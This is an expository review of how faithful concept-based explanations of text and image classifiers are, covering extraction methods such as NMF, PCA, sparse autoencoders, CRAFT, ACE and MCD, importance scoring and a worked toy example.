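# Evaluating the faithfulness of concept-based explanations for text and image classifiers

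## What a concept-based explanation claims and when it is faithful

A concept-based explanation describes a classifier's decision using a few properties, called concepts, that a person can recognise. For a photograph of a car the concepts might be "wheel" and "windscreen"; for an angry customer's e-mail, "complaint about price". Each concept comes with a number for how much it mattered to the decision. Researchers in explainable AI have built many methods for finding concepts, and two methods applied to the same classifier can return quite different lists. How convincing each list looks is a poor guide to which one describes the classifier better.

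### The classifier and its parts

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which work in layers. The first layer turns the pixels or words into a list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another list, and so on until the last layer gives one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit a set of labelled examples. Nobody chooses the numbers that the intermediate layers produce, and training doesn't require any single number to represent something people have a word for.

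To explain such a network, one picks a layer and cuts the network in two there. The numbers that the network computes for an input at that layer are its *activations*. The part after the cut, which turns activations into class scores, is the *head*. In symbols,

f(x) = g(h(x)),

where x is the input, h(x) the vector of activations, g the head and f(x) the class scores. Where the input is clear from the context, h alone stands for the activations. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write it this way, and so do several later papers. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, use g for the first part and f for the head, which can trip up anyone reading the two side by side.

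The cut often falls just before the last layer, where the head is usually simplest because it computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Text and image classifiers are much alike from there on. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) cuts DistilBERT, a small language model, at this point and gets one vector for the whole text. An image network that averages over positions also produces one vector per picture. The choice of layer limits what an explanation can cover. Concepts found just before the last layer describe what the head does with the activations, but not how the earlier layers produced them.

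### What the explanation adds

On top of the cut network, the explanation puts concepts, concept scores and importance scores.

A *concept* is a property of inputs that the explanation uses to describe the model's decision. It also has a location in the network, usually a direction in the space of activations, sometimes a subspace or a single unit. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, call it a virtual neuron: a function that takes the activations and returns one number, with a positive number meaning that the concept is active. That number is the *concept score*, which measures how strongly the concept is present in one input. An *encoder* E computes all the concept scores at once, c = E(h), and a *decoder* D goes back the other way and rebuilds an approximation of the activations, ĥ = D(c). In the commonest arrangement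 the decoder only multiplies and adds:

ĥ = c₁·v₁ + c₂·v₂ + … + cₖ·vₖ,

where v₁ to vₖ are the concept directions. As Fel and colleagues point out, several well-known methods share this form and differ mainly in the constraints they put on the scores and the directions.

With only a few concepts, ĥ will rarely equal h. Running the head g on ĥ gives g(D(E(h(x)))), a second set of class scores computed only from the information the concepts retain. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods often measure each concept's contribution to this reconstructed prediction, which may differ from the original.

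The *importance score* is how much of a class score the explanation attributes to a concept. It is separate from the concept score. For example, a photograph full of sky may have a high concept score for "sky" while the head gives sky no weight in the score for "dog". Some importance scores apply to a single input and others to a whole class.

Someone still has to name the concepts, since a direction is only a list of numbers. For images, people look at the crops that score highest on a concept and identify what they have in common. For text, Poché and colleagues tried two methods. One lists the five words that activate the concept most strongly. The other uses a language model to generate candidate labels with example sentences, then picks the label whose sentences activate the concept most. They reasonably object that most evaluations check the directions but ignore the naming, since a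 direction may be exactly what the head relies on and still have the wrong label.

A heatmap, the more familiar kind of explanation, colours each pixel of an image or each word of a text by how much it affected the output. *CRAFT* (2022), which presents a concept method for images, describes the difference between heatmaps and concept-based explanations as one between "where" and "what". A heatmap marks a region, but the viewer has to guess whether its colour, texture or shape mattered. A heatmap also holds for only one input, whereas the link between a concept and the activations holds across inputs, as the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) notes. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe an experiment with captioned pictures, such as a cab with the word "cab" printed below it. The experimenters trained some classifiers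 to depend on the object and others on the caption, then asked 50 people which was which. With heatmaps, 52% got it right, which is about chance. With importance scores for concepts, they were right almost every time. The comparison slightly favours concepts, because the experimenters supplied the relevant ones themselves.

### Faithful and plausible

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, while *plausibility* is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.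 *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also warns that such an explanation may deceive users about the rationale behind a model's behaviour.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful because people judge it by what they would have expected. "Wheel" is a sensible reason for calling something a car, but the network may instead have used the strip of road under most cars in its training pictures. Which one it used depends on the activations and the head, not on what a viewer finds sensible. Showing that people work better with an explanation doesn't establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions,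 even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of the explanation's quality. They also exclude human-made labels, because explanations of wrong predictions should be as testable as explanations of right ones.

Experiments support this caution. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with versions whose weights had been replaced by random numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active concepts from a large set, extracted concepts from each model. A language model described each concept, then used the description to judge which highlighted examples fitted it. In many settings,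 the descriptions for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

This experiment shows that a concept can have a clear description without the network having learned to use it. It does not quite prove that the concepts were unfaithful. A random network still passes its input along in some form, and an SAE may describe that modest computation correctly; the concepts from random networks did tend to respond to one or a few particular words. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model trained and froze parts of the SAE at random values, or held them close to random values. These SAEs had an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Both experiments used language models rather than classifiers, but Kumar and Ahuja similarly report that many visually compelling explanations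 of image classifiers are unfaithful by their measure.

Conversely, a set of concepts can keep nearly all the information the classifier head needs even though nobody can say what any of them means. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, a modest number of random directions is enough to reconstruct the activations and therefore the predictions.

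Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. An explanation leaves things out on purpose, so it will always be wrong on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that collecting such counterexamples has become unproductive. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Faithfulness may even depend on the concept. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audited two ways of obtaining concepts from medical images. It found one more faithful for lesions in several datasets, while the other gave particularly consistent results for vessels.

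### Completeness, fidelity, stability, readability

No one has a list, in human terms, of what a real network computes, so researchers cannot check an explanation directly. They measure narrower properties instead.

*Completeness* is how well the concepts together can recover the model's outputs. Yeh and colleagues explain that this measure is needed because each concept on a list may be mildly related to the prediction while the one that determines it is missing. *Fidelity* is the agreement between the model's outputs and those obtained when the reconstruction ĥ replaces the activations h. Completeness depends on the best possible function of the concept scores, whereas fidelity depends on the explanation's own decoder. An explanation with good concepts and a poor decoder can be complete and still have low fidelity.

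*Stability* is how little the explanation changes under a new random seed or a small change to the data sample or input. Fel and colleagues test it by extracting concepts from different subsets of the same data and comparing the directions. Instability is a bad sign, because the description of the classifier changed while the classifier stayed the same. Stability is much weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time.

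*Readability* is how well people can understand the concepts. Li and colleagues estimate it without human raters by measuring the semantic similarity of the words that most activate a concept. Like plausibility, readability is not evidence of faithfulness, but an explanation that people can't understand is of little use.

Papers do not consistently use these meanings. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a set of concept scores faithful when they match the intended concepts, so that the score for "yellow belly" is high when the bird has a yellow belly. A classifier could pass that test without using the belly to make its prediction. Poché and colleagues include completeness and fidelity under faithfulness. When two papers report "faithfulness", it is worth checking which things each one compared.

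### General and architecture-dependent methods

Methods also differ in what they need from the network. A *general extractor* finds concepts from activation vectors, either alone or with the head's outputs, so the same procedure can run on a film-review classifier and a dog-breed classifier. An *architecture-dependent method* needs a property of one kind of network, such as activations laid out as a spatial map, or is built into the network from the start, like a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of concepts and then bases its decision on them alone. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which writes activations as sums of non-negative parts, is general in principle but cannot take negative numbers. Kumar and Ahuja had to leave out two NMF methods when they moved to a vision transformer, an image network with negative activations, and Poché and colleagues fine-tuned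 versions of two text models to keep the activations positive. Kumar and Ahuja hold that building the explanation into the model removes the need for faithfulness checks, while Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone still has to verify. Jacovi and Goldberg's position is safer for someone comparing explanations, since a network may encode information in its concept scores that the concept names do not describe.

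### A toy classifier

A small example makes the tests easier to follow. The classifier below is invented for illustration; it corresponds to no real system and no published experiment. It has three activations, h = (h1, h2, h3), and two classes. The head computes

score for class A = 2·h1 + h3,

score for class B = 2·h2.

There are two inputs. Both truly belong to class A, and the classifier gets both right, the second by a narrow margin.

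| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score for A | Score for B | Prediction | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | A | A |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | A | A |

The explanation has two concepts, one for h1 and one for h2. Its encoder copies the first two activations, E(h) = (h1, h2), and its decoder restores them and sets the third to zero, D(c₁, c₂) = (c₁, c₂, 0). Its importance scores are the head's weights, so the first concept scores 2 for class A and 0 for class B, and the second scores 0 for A and 2 for B.

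Everything in this explanation is correct, and it is simple, with one concept for each class. But it omits h3, which supplies 3 of the 7 points for class A on the first input and 3 of the 5 on the second. A person who saw only the explanation would have no reason to suspect that h3 existed.

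## General extractors that run on any network's activations

The toy explanation was simple because each of its concepts was a single activation. A layer in a real network has hundreds or thousands of activations, and a single one rarely corresponds to anything a person would name. Most methods therefore look for directions that combine many activations. A general extractor finds such directions in a table of recorded activations.

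### The common procedure

The user chooses a layer, runs a collection of inputs through the network and records that layer's activations. Fel and colleagues used 16,000 images for each class. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) say their text method needs 10,000 to 100,000 sentences. Many methods first cut the inputs into crops or sentences, in the hope that each piece will contain only one concept. A language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), so the user must also choose which vector represents a passage of text. For BERT, a widely used language model, Le Bail and colleagues use the vector of the special token that gathers information about the whole text. For models that generate text, they use the vector of the token just before the label.

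The recorded activations form a matrix H with one row per input and one column per activation. The extractor looks for two smaller matrices, C and V, such that

H ≈ C·Vᵀ.

Each row of C holds the k concept scores of one input, and each column of V is a concept direction, so every row of this equation is the decoder formula ĥ = c₁·v₁ + … + cₖ·vₖ. For a new input, the method keeps the directions fixed and computes only new scores.

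The remaining steps are to give each concept an importance score and to label it from its highest-scoring inputs. In one film-review classifier, the list of the most common words in the 500 phrases closest to a concept began with "worst" and "ever". If the scores can be negative, both extremes help describe the concept, so Poché and colleagues list the five lowest-scoring words as well as the five highest.

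### Five extractors as one problem

Fel and colleagues identify the problem that the extractors share, each under its own constraints, as dictionary learning:

minimise ‖H − C·Vᵀ‖² over C and V,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The matrix V is the dictionary.

The constraints matter because reconstruction error alone cannot determine the concepts. For any invertible k × k matrix M, replacing C by C·M and Vᵀ by M⁻¹·Vᵀ leaves the product unchanged. The new directions may be very different from the old ones, yet they reconstruct every activation equally well. Two explanations can therefore have the same fidelity but use different concepts.

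| Extractor | Constraint | Concepts active in one input |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row of C has a single 1, the rest zeros | one |
| PCA | the columns of V are orthogonal and of length 1 | usually all |
| ICA | the columns of C are as statistically independent as possible | usually all |
| NMF | C and V have no negative entries | some |
| SAE | an encoder computes C, with at most K non-zero entries per row | at most K |

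**k-means** sorts the activation vectors into k clusters and takes the centre of each cluster as a concept. ACE, an image method from 2019, applies it to segments of pictures. Each reconstruction is a cluster centre, so it stays close to activations that the network produces. But the method gives each input exactly one concept, so a photograph of a dog on grass has to count as either dog or grass. Cutting the picture into segments reduces this problem, though Fel and colleagues warn that segments can introduce biases.

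**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the directions along which the activations vary most. No other linear method reconstructs the activations with a smaller squared error using the same number of concepts (the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem). PCA can miss a feature that is present in every input, because that feature doesn't vary. Fel and colleagues give the example of dog heads in a collection of dog photographs.

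The same thing happens in the toy classifier. Its two inputs have activations (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), with an average of (1.5, 1.5, 3). PCA subtracts this average, and what remains lies along one direction, (1, −1, 0), so a single concept reconstructs both inputs perfectly. No concept represents the third activation, because it equals 3 for both inputs and is subtracted with the average, even though the score for class A depends on it. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which many papers treat as interchangeable with PCA, can skip the subtraction, and then its first direction tends to capture the features common to all inputs.

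PCA can also reconstruct negative activations at a layer that never produces any. Many layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the head has never received negative activations from them.

**Independent component analysis (ICA)** fits the scheme of Fel and colleagues, though it is not one of their four cases. Usually, PCA first reduces the activations to k directions and rescales the scores to equal variance. ICA then rotates the axes until the scores are as independent as possible, so that knowing one helps little in predicting the others. This determines a particular rotation only if the scores don't follow a bell curve. The concepts ICA finds often have scores near zero for most inputs and high for a few. Rotating the axes doesn't change the reconstruction, so PCA and ICA with the same k have identical fidelity, and choosing between them requires some other test.

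**Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF)** only lets concepts add to one another, never cancel out. This encourages concepts that are parts of things, such as an ear, fur or a patch of grass. Most inputs use several concepts but not all of them, and Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise between k-means, which uses one concept per input, and PCA, which uses all of them. However, the solution isn't always unique. For the toy classifier, NMF with two concepts could return the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with scores 2 and 1 for the first input and 1 and 2 for the second, or it could return the two activation vectors themselves as the directions. Both solutions reconstruct the activations exactly.

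**Sparse autoencoders (SAEs)** learn the encoder along with the directions. In the form that Le Bail and colleagues use, the equations are

c = σ(W₁·h + b₁),

ĥ = W₂·c + b₂,

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned numbers and the columns of W₂ are the concept directions. The function σ enforces sparsity. Earlier SAEs added a penalty on the size of the scores to the training loss. The *TopK* rule is more direct: it keeps the K largest scores and sets the others to zero, so the user decides how many concepts each input may use. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, divided by the squared distance between h and the average activations of the batch. A value of 1 means that the SAE does no better than the average would.

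An SAE usually has more concepts than the layer has activations. This design is based on the superposition hypothesis that networks store more features than they have activations by letting the features' directions overlap. A drawback is that some concepts "die" during training, meaning they no longer respond to any input. A common remedy is to add a term to the loss that reactivates unused concepts.

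### Extractors that also use the head

All five extractors can run without using the head. They preserve whatever is large or variable in the activations, which may not be what decides the class. In the toy classifier, an error of 1 in the first activation changes the score for A by 2, while the same error in the third changes it by 1. NMF penalizes the two errors equally.

How much reconstruction error affects the class scores depends on the head. Kůr and colleagues show that the typical error in the scores is at most a constant times the typical reconstruction error, provided the head cannot amplify small differences without limit. But the constant can be large. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a network classified correctly, rebuilt their activations with CRAFT, the NMF-based image method, and ran the network's head on the rebuilt activations. The head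 classified only 40% of the "train" images correctly.

*ConceptSHAP*, from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, brings the head into the search itself. Its encoder computes how well each piece of the input aligns with each concept direction and sets values below a threshold to zero. The decoder is a small neural network with 500 hidden units, which turns the scores back into activations. The original head, left unchanged, then produces class probabilities. Training adjusts the directions and the decoder to maximise

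log P(y | c) + λ₁·(similarity of concepts to their nearest pieces) − λ₂·(similarity of concepts to one another),

where P(y | c) is the probability that the head gives to class y when it works from the concept scores. The second term is there to make the concepts recognisable, since it pulls each direction towards actual crops or phrases, and the third keeps them distinct. The first term is a trainable stand-in for the completeness score that Yeh and colleagues propose.

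In the 2019 version, y is the correct label from the data set, not the network's prediction. This matters for faithfulness because, where the network is wrong, training pushes the concepts towards the correct label instead of the network's answer. The effect may be small for a classifier that is right nine times out of ten, but people often want an explanation of its mistakes.

Yeh and colleagues ran the same method on images and text. For a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, they looked for 70 concepts and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. One responded to grass and mattered for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. For a classifier of film reviews, they divided each review into ten-word stretches and looked for four concepts. Two were mostly negative, one mostly discussed the plot, and one consisted largely of praise such as "excellent" and "wonderful".

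Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, object that concepts found this way may correlate with the prediction without influencing it. Their comparison is with ice cream and sunburn: hot weather brings more of both, but ice cream burns nobody. In a network whose head computes weighted sums, such a concept is a direction to which the head gives almost no weight. Their method, *HI-Concept*, keeps the encoder and decoder of ConceptSHAP and minimises a sum of four losses:

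- a prediction loss, the cross-entropy between the head's outputs on h and on ĥ, so that the target is the model's own output;
- the ConceptSHAP terms that keep concepts close to real inputs and apart from one another;
- an auto-encoding loss, the mean squared difference between h and ĥ;
- a causal loss, −Σ |g(ĥ without concept i) − g(ĥ)|, which falls as the removal of concepts changes the output more.

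Zhao and colleagues then left out the losses one at a time, using a BERT classifier of news topics. Removing the causal loss halved the concepts' average impact, from 0.058 to 0.029, but barely changed the share of predictions the reconstruction recovered, which went from 99.90% to 99.92%. Removing the prediction loss reduced that share to 68%.

These numbers show that the loss does what its designers intended. It is harder to say whether the explanation became more faithful. The decoder is trainable too, so it can learn to rebuild very different activations when a score goes to zero, even if the original network hardly depended on that property. Because the method is trained to produce large effects, it should also do well on a test that measures them. Zhao and colleagues say that users should not accept the concepts as ground truth.

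*FACE* changes NMF less drastically. It keeps the non-negative C and V and adds one term:

minimise ½·‖H − C·Vᵀ‖² + λ·KL(p ‖ q).

p holds the class probabilities computed from the original activations, and q holds those computed from the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over the classes, is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. The standard update rules for NMF no longer work with this term, so Bhusal and colleagues alternate small gradient steps on C and V and set negative entries to zero after each step.

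They claim a guarantee, which rests on a known result called Pinsker's inequality:

|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … ≤ √(2·KL(p ‖ q)).

If the KL divergence for an input is 0.02, the differences in class probabilities add up to at most 0.2, and no single probability can be off by more than 0.1. This bound is correct, but it is weaker than the word "guarantee" may suggest. It depends on the KL divergence measured after training, and FACE doesn't ensure in advance that this will be small, although a larger λ pushes it down. The same bound holds for k-means or PCA once their KL divergence has been measured. It also applies only to the concepts taken together, and many different ways of dividing the activations into concepts can give a small divergence.

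Bhusal and colleagues also argue that the extra term makes the output respond almost linearly to changes in the concept scores. That doesn't follow from the inequality, which compares the outputs for two sets of activations and doesn't cover the effect of then changing a score. They tested FACE on image datasets, but its loss isn't specific to images and would work for any text classifier with non-negative activations.

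An SAE's training can also use the model's outputs. In *ClassifSAE*, Le Bail and colleagues set aside a small group of the SAE's concepts and train a second classifier to reproduce the language model's predictions from that group alone. The rest of the SAE can store whatever else the reconstruction needs. A further loss term limits the share of inputs on which any one concept may be active, because they had found that some concepts responded to a very large part of the data and largely duplicated one another. However, the second classifier isn't the model's head, so it can succeed with concepts that predict the output but that the head ignores.

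### Assigning importance

Several methods estimate how much each extracted concept contributed to a class score. *Gradient times input* multiplies the concept score by the rate at which the class score changes with it. *Occlusion* sets the concept score to zero, rebuilds the activations and records how far the class score falls.

When the decoder and the head both compute only weighted sums, Kůr and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same answer:

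importance of concept i = cᵢ·(vᵢ·w),

where w holds the head's weights for the class and vᵢ·w is the sum of the products of their entries. These importances, together with the constants in the decoder and head, add up to the class score for the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues show that in this situation both methods are also optimal under three common tests of importance scores. That is a good practical reason for cutting the network just before its last layer.

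In the toy classifier, the weights for class A are (2, 0, 1), so the NMF directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have weights of 3 and 1. On the first input, the concepts contribute 2·3 = 6 and 1·1 = 1, which add up to the head's score of 7. With the other NMF solution, whose directions are the two inputs themselves, the first concept contributes all 7 points and the second contributes none. Both explanations are arithmetically right, but the second is uninformative because the concept it uses to explain the score is the input itself.

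If the head is not linear, the methods can give counterintuitive results and differ from each other. Suppose that two concepts each have a score of 1 and the class score is their sum, capped at 1. Removing both concepts reduces the class score to zero, but removing either one leaves it at 1, so occlusion gives each an importance of zero. Gradient times input does the same, because the sum is above the cap and small changes in either concept's score don't change the class score.

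*Shapley values*, an idea from game theory, handle this case better. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each adds when its turn comes. The Shapley value is the average. In the example, whichever concept comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. In general, with N the set of all k concepts and η(S) the value of a subset S,

sᵢ = Σ |S|!·(k − |S| − 1)!/k! · [η(S with i) − η(S)],

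where the sum runs over all subsets S of N that leave out concept i. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and the shares of a weighted sum of two values are the weighted sums of the shares. The cost is the number of subsets. Ten concepts have 1,024, but the 53 animal concepts have about nine quadrillion, so the calculation has to rely on sampling or some other approximation.

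In ConceptSHAP the value η(S) is the completeness of the subset S, not a class score, so the resulting importance measures something different from occlusion. Yeh and colleagues appended phrases typical of each concept to the test film reviews and measured the average prediction, which started at 0.516. Phrases from the bluntest negative concept ("wasting my time") lowered it to 0.103, while those from a milder one lowered it only to 0.364. But the milder concept had the higher Shapley value, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the blunt concept misses. The four Shapley values add up to 0.90, although by the first condition they should add up to the completeness of 0.97.

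CRAFT and its successors use *Sobol indices* instead. They repeatedly multiply the concept scores by random numbers between 0 and 1 and run the head on the result, then calculate how much of the variation in the output depends on each concept, alone or in combination with others. The indices capture interactions but have no sign, so a concept that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it. They also exaggerate differences between concepts. With a linear head, the indices are proportional to the squares of the contributions, so the toy concepts that supplied 6 and 1 of the 7 points would get 0.97 and 0.03.

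### From images to text

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapts to text an image method called CRAFT, which applies NMF to the activations of image crops. It keeps CRAFT's factorization and Sobol indices but changes the first and last steps, which work directly with the input.

The method of Jourdan and colleagues uses text excerpts instead of image crops. The user decides whether an excerpt is the whole text, a sentence of at least six words or a clause. Single words are excluded because the researchers consider their meaning too unfocused to explain anything. They collect excerpts from texts that the model assigned to one class, whether or not that label is correct, and factorize the activations of the last layer. A concept counts as present in an excerpt when its score is among the highest 10%.

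To label concepts, these extractors remove one word at a time from an excerpt, run the shortened excerpt through the network, and recalculate its concept scores. They then show the user the words whose removal lowers a concept's score most. Because this procedure doesn't examine the network's computation before the chosen layer, it avoids the dispute over whether attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words, can serve as an explanation.

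Jourdan and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and to an older type of text network. The method requires non-negative activations, which image networks with ReLU produce automatically but many language models don't. Using excerpts may also be a problem, because a classifier trained on whole reviews may behave unusually on a single clause. The concepts would then describe its behaviour on fragments rather than on whole reviews. The same concern applies to image crops.

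### What the user still has to choose

None of these methods chooses the layer. Yeh and colleagues suggest starting with the layer closest to the prediction and moving back until the user is happy with the concepts. This is sensible for readability but has little to do with faithfulness. Zhao and colleagues tried four layers of BERT. In the last layer, most concepts corresponded to a single class, so an explanation of why a story was classified as sport may show little more than that it was about sport. Earlier layers gave more abstract concepts that were shared across classes, including some purely grammatical ones, such as a concept for nouns. Removing a concept changed the output by about 0.150 on average at the earlier layers, compared with 0.058 at the last. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the earlier concepts belonging to individual tokens, whereas those in the last layer describe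 the whole text.

The user also chooses the number of concepts. Zhao and colleagues tried between 3 and 100. Using more concepts recovered more of the predictions, but removing a concept usually had the largest effect when there were about as many concepts as classes. Fidelity alone isn't enough to choose the number, since PCA with as many concepts as activations reconstructs the activations perfectly without simplifying them.

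Finally, the user must choose between separate concepts for each class and one set for all classes. CRAFT and COCKATIEL factorize each class separately, while ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept and Poché and colleagues use a common set. Separate concepts can capture finer distinctions within a class, but "fur" for dogs and "fur" for cats may then be two different directions, which makes it hard to say why the network chose one animal over the other. In a common set, each direction has an importance for every class, so the classes can be compared directly. The choice also affects which concepts an extractor can find. For example, dog heads are constant in a collection of dog photographs, but they vary once the collection includes cars, so PCA can then give them a concept.

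## Methods that depend on the architecture

A general extractor needs only a table of activation vectors. Architecture-dependent methods need more, and they either explain a trained network or build concepts into a new one. In a comparison of explanations for one classifier, methods of the first kind can be used only if they support its architecture, while methods of the second kind produce a different classifier.

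### Explaining a finished image classifier

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, the k-means method that works on image segments. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and has four steps.

1. A simple segmentation algorithm divides every picture into patches of similar colour, three times over, into about 15, 50 and 80 patches. The large patches tend to hold whole objects and the small ones textures.
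2. ACE stretches each segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, fills the empty part of the frame with a constant colour and records the activations.
3. k-means clusters the segments by their activations, and ACE discards those far from their cluster's centre. Asphalt appears in nearly every picture of a police van and forms a cluster, while the grass in a single picture drops out.
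4. Each remaining cluster is a concept and receives an importance score.

The importance score comes from an older method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of a concept's examples from those of random images, and uses the classifier's weights as the concept direction. The importance score is the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction. The size of the rise doesn't affect the importance score. With a linear head, the rate of change is the same for every image, so the share can only be 0 or 1. In the toy classifier, the first and third activations would both get 1 for class A, although one has twice the weight of the other.

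ACE can find unexpected reasons. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them.

ACE's weak point is its second step, which can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a stretched tyre on a plain background. The network may respond to such an input differently than to a tyre on a car, so ACE needs an image classifier that tolerates changes of scale and proportion. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) adds that ACE segments images without using the model, so a segment may not match anything the network recognises.

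ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) finds concepts in a network's activations without dividing pictures into segments. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, keeps its activations in a grid called a feature map. Each position in the grid corresponds to a region of the picture and has its own vector, with one number per channel. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, use the vector at each position of every picture as one row of the matrix H and apply NMF. This gives each concept a score at each position. They can enlarge the grid of scores for a concept and lay it over the picture to show where the concept is.

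In many convolutional networks, the head averages the last feature map over all positions and then applies a single linear layer. The class score is then

average score of concept 1 · (v₁·w) + … + average score of concept k · (vₖ·w) + r·w + b,

where w holds the layer's weights for the class, b is its constant and r is the average of whatever NMF failed to reconstruct. The importance of concept i is vᵢ·w, which is exact and the same for every picture. At an earlier layer, ICE has to estimate the weights by averaging gradients over many pictures, and they may no longer suit any particular one.

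In the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, all positions share the same directions. This seems inconsistent with the criticism in *CRAFT* that the approach ties concepts to a location, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as two concepts. A fairer criticism is that the term r·w contributes to the class score but belongs to no concept.

CRAFT goes back to using pieces of pictures, but cuts them as rectangular crops. Many current networks are trained on crops, so crops resemble their training data more than segments on a grey background do. For each class, CRAFT collects the pictures that the network assigned to that class, whatever their true label, and averages each crop's feature map into one vector before applying NMF. Selecting pictures by predicted class lets CRAFT explain the network's mistakes. For example, a ResNet50 network labelled an astronaut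 on the moon a "shovel", and the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow.

When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest on it and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer. The rationale is that a network gradually merges the activations of a class on the way to the output, so an earlier layer may still separate things that a later one combines. In a test with 37 non-experts, the share who could spot a crop from a different concept rose from 61% to 67% with these sub-concepts. The rise among 36 experts was not statistically significant. Both results measure how easily people can make sense of the concepts. The second factorization finds patterns that occur together with the original concept, but it doesn't establish that the network computes the concept from those patterns.

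Averaging over positions also loses the location of a concept. To recover it, CRAFT computes how the concept scores change with each pixel. The scores solve an optimisation problem and have no explicit formula, so CRAFT differentiates the conditions that any solution must satisfy. Ordinary heatmap methods can then produce a map for each concept, though the map is only as faithful as the heatmap method.

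Both ICE and CRAFT rely on NMF, so neither can run on a vision transformer with negative activations. MCD, the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, can run on such models and includes the unexplained remainder in the explanation. It also does not assume that a concept is a single direction. A dog's head seen from the front and from the side may produce activations that differ in several ways, and MCD can represent them with one subspace, a flat region spanned by several directions.

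To find the subspaces, MCD collects activation vectors from the positions of the feature map and writes each as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Vectors from the same subspace tend to need one another, so this reveals which belong together. A clustering step forms the groups, and PCA finds the main directions of each group. Everything at right angles to all of these directions becomes one further component, the orthogonal complement. Provided that the subspaces don't overlap, each activation vector splits in exactly one way:

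h = h₁ + … + hₖ + h⊥,

where hᵢ is the part in concept i and h⊥ the remainder. The length of hᵢ measures how strongly the concept is present. If only a linear layer follows, the class score splits in the same way:

class score = h₁·w + … + hₖ·w + h⊥·w + b.

Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation. It uses the network's own weights, without approximation or retraining. But it holds for any choice of subspaces, including useless ones, because h⊥ contains whatever they miss. The contributions, including that of h⊥, therefore always add up to the score, even if the concepts account for little of it.

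A second quantity addresses that question. It is the share of the squared weight vector that lies within the concepts:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|².

In the toy classifier, the weights for class A are (2, 0, 1). If the concepts cover the first two activations, w⊥ is (0, 0, 1) and η = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, yet the remainder supplies 3 of the 5 points on the second input. Because η depends only on the weights, it can be high even when the uncovered activation is large. In their experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until η reached 0.5, which leaves half the squared weight outside the named concepts. In their police van example, the remainder mainly covered the background and was the only part that counted against the class.

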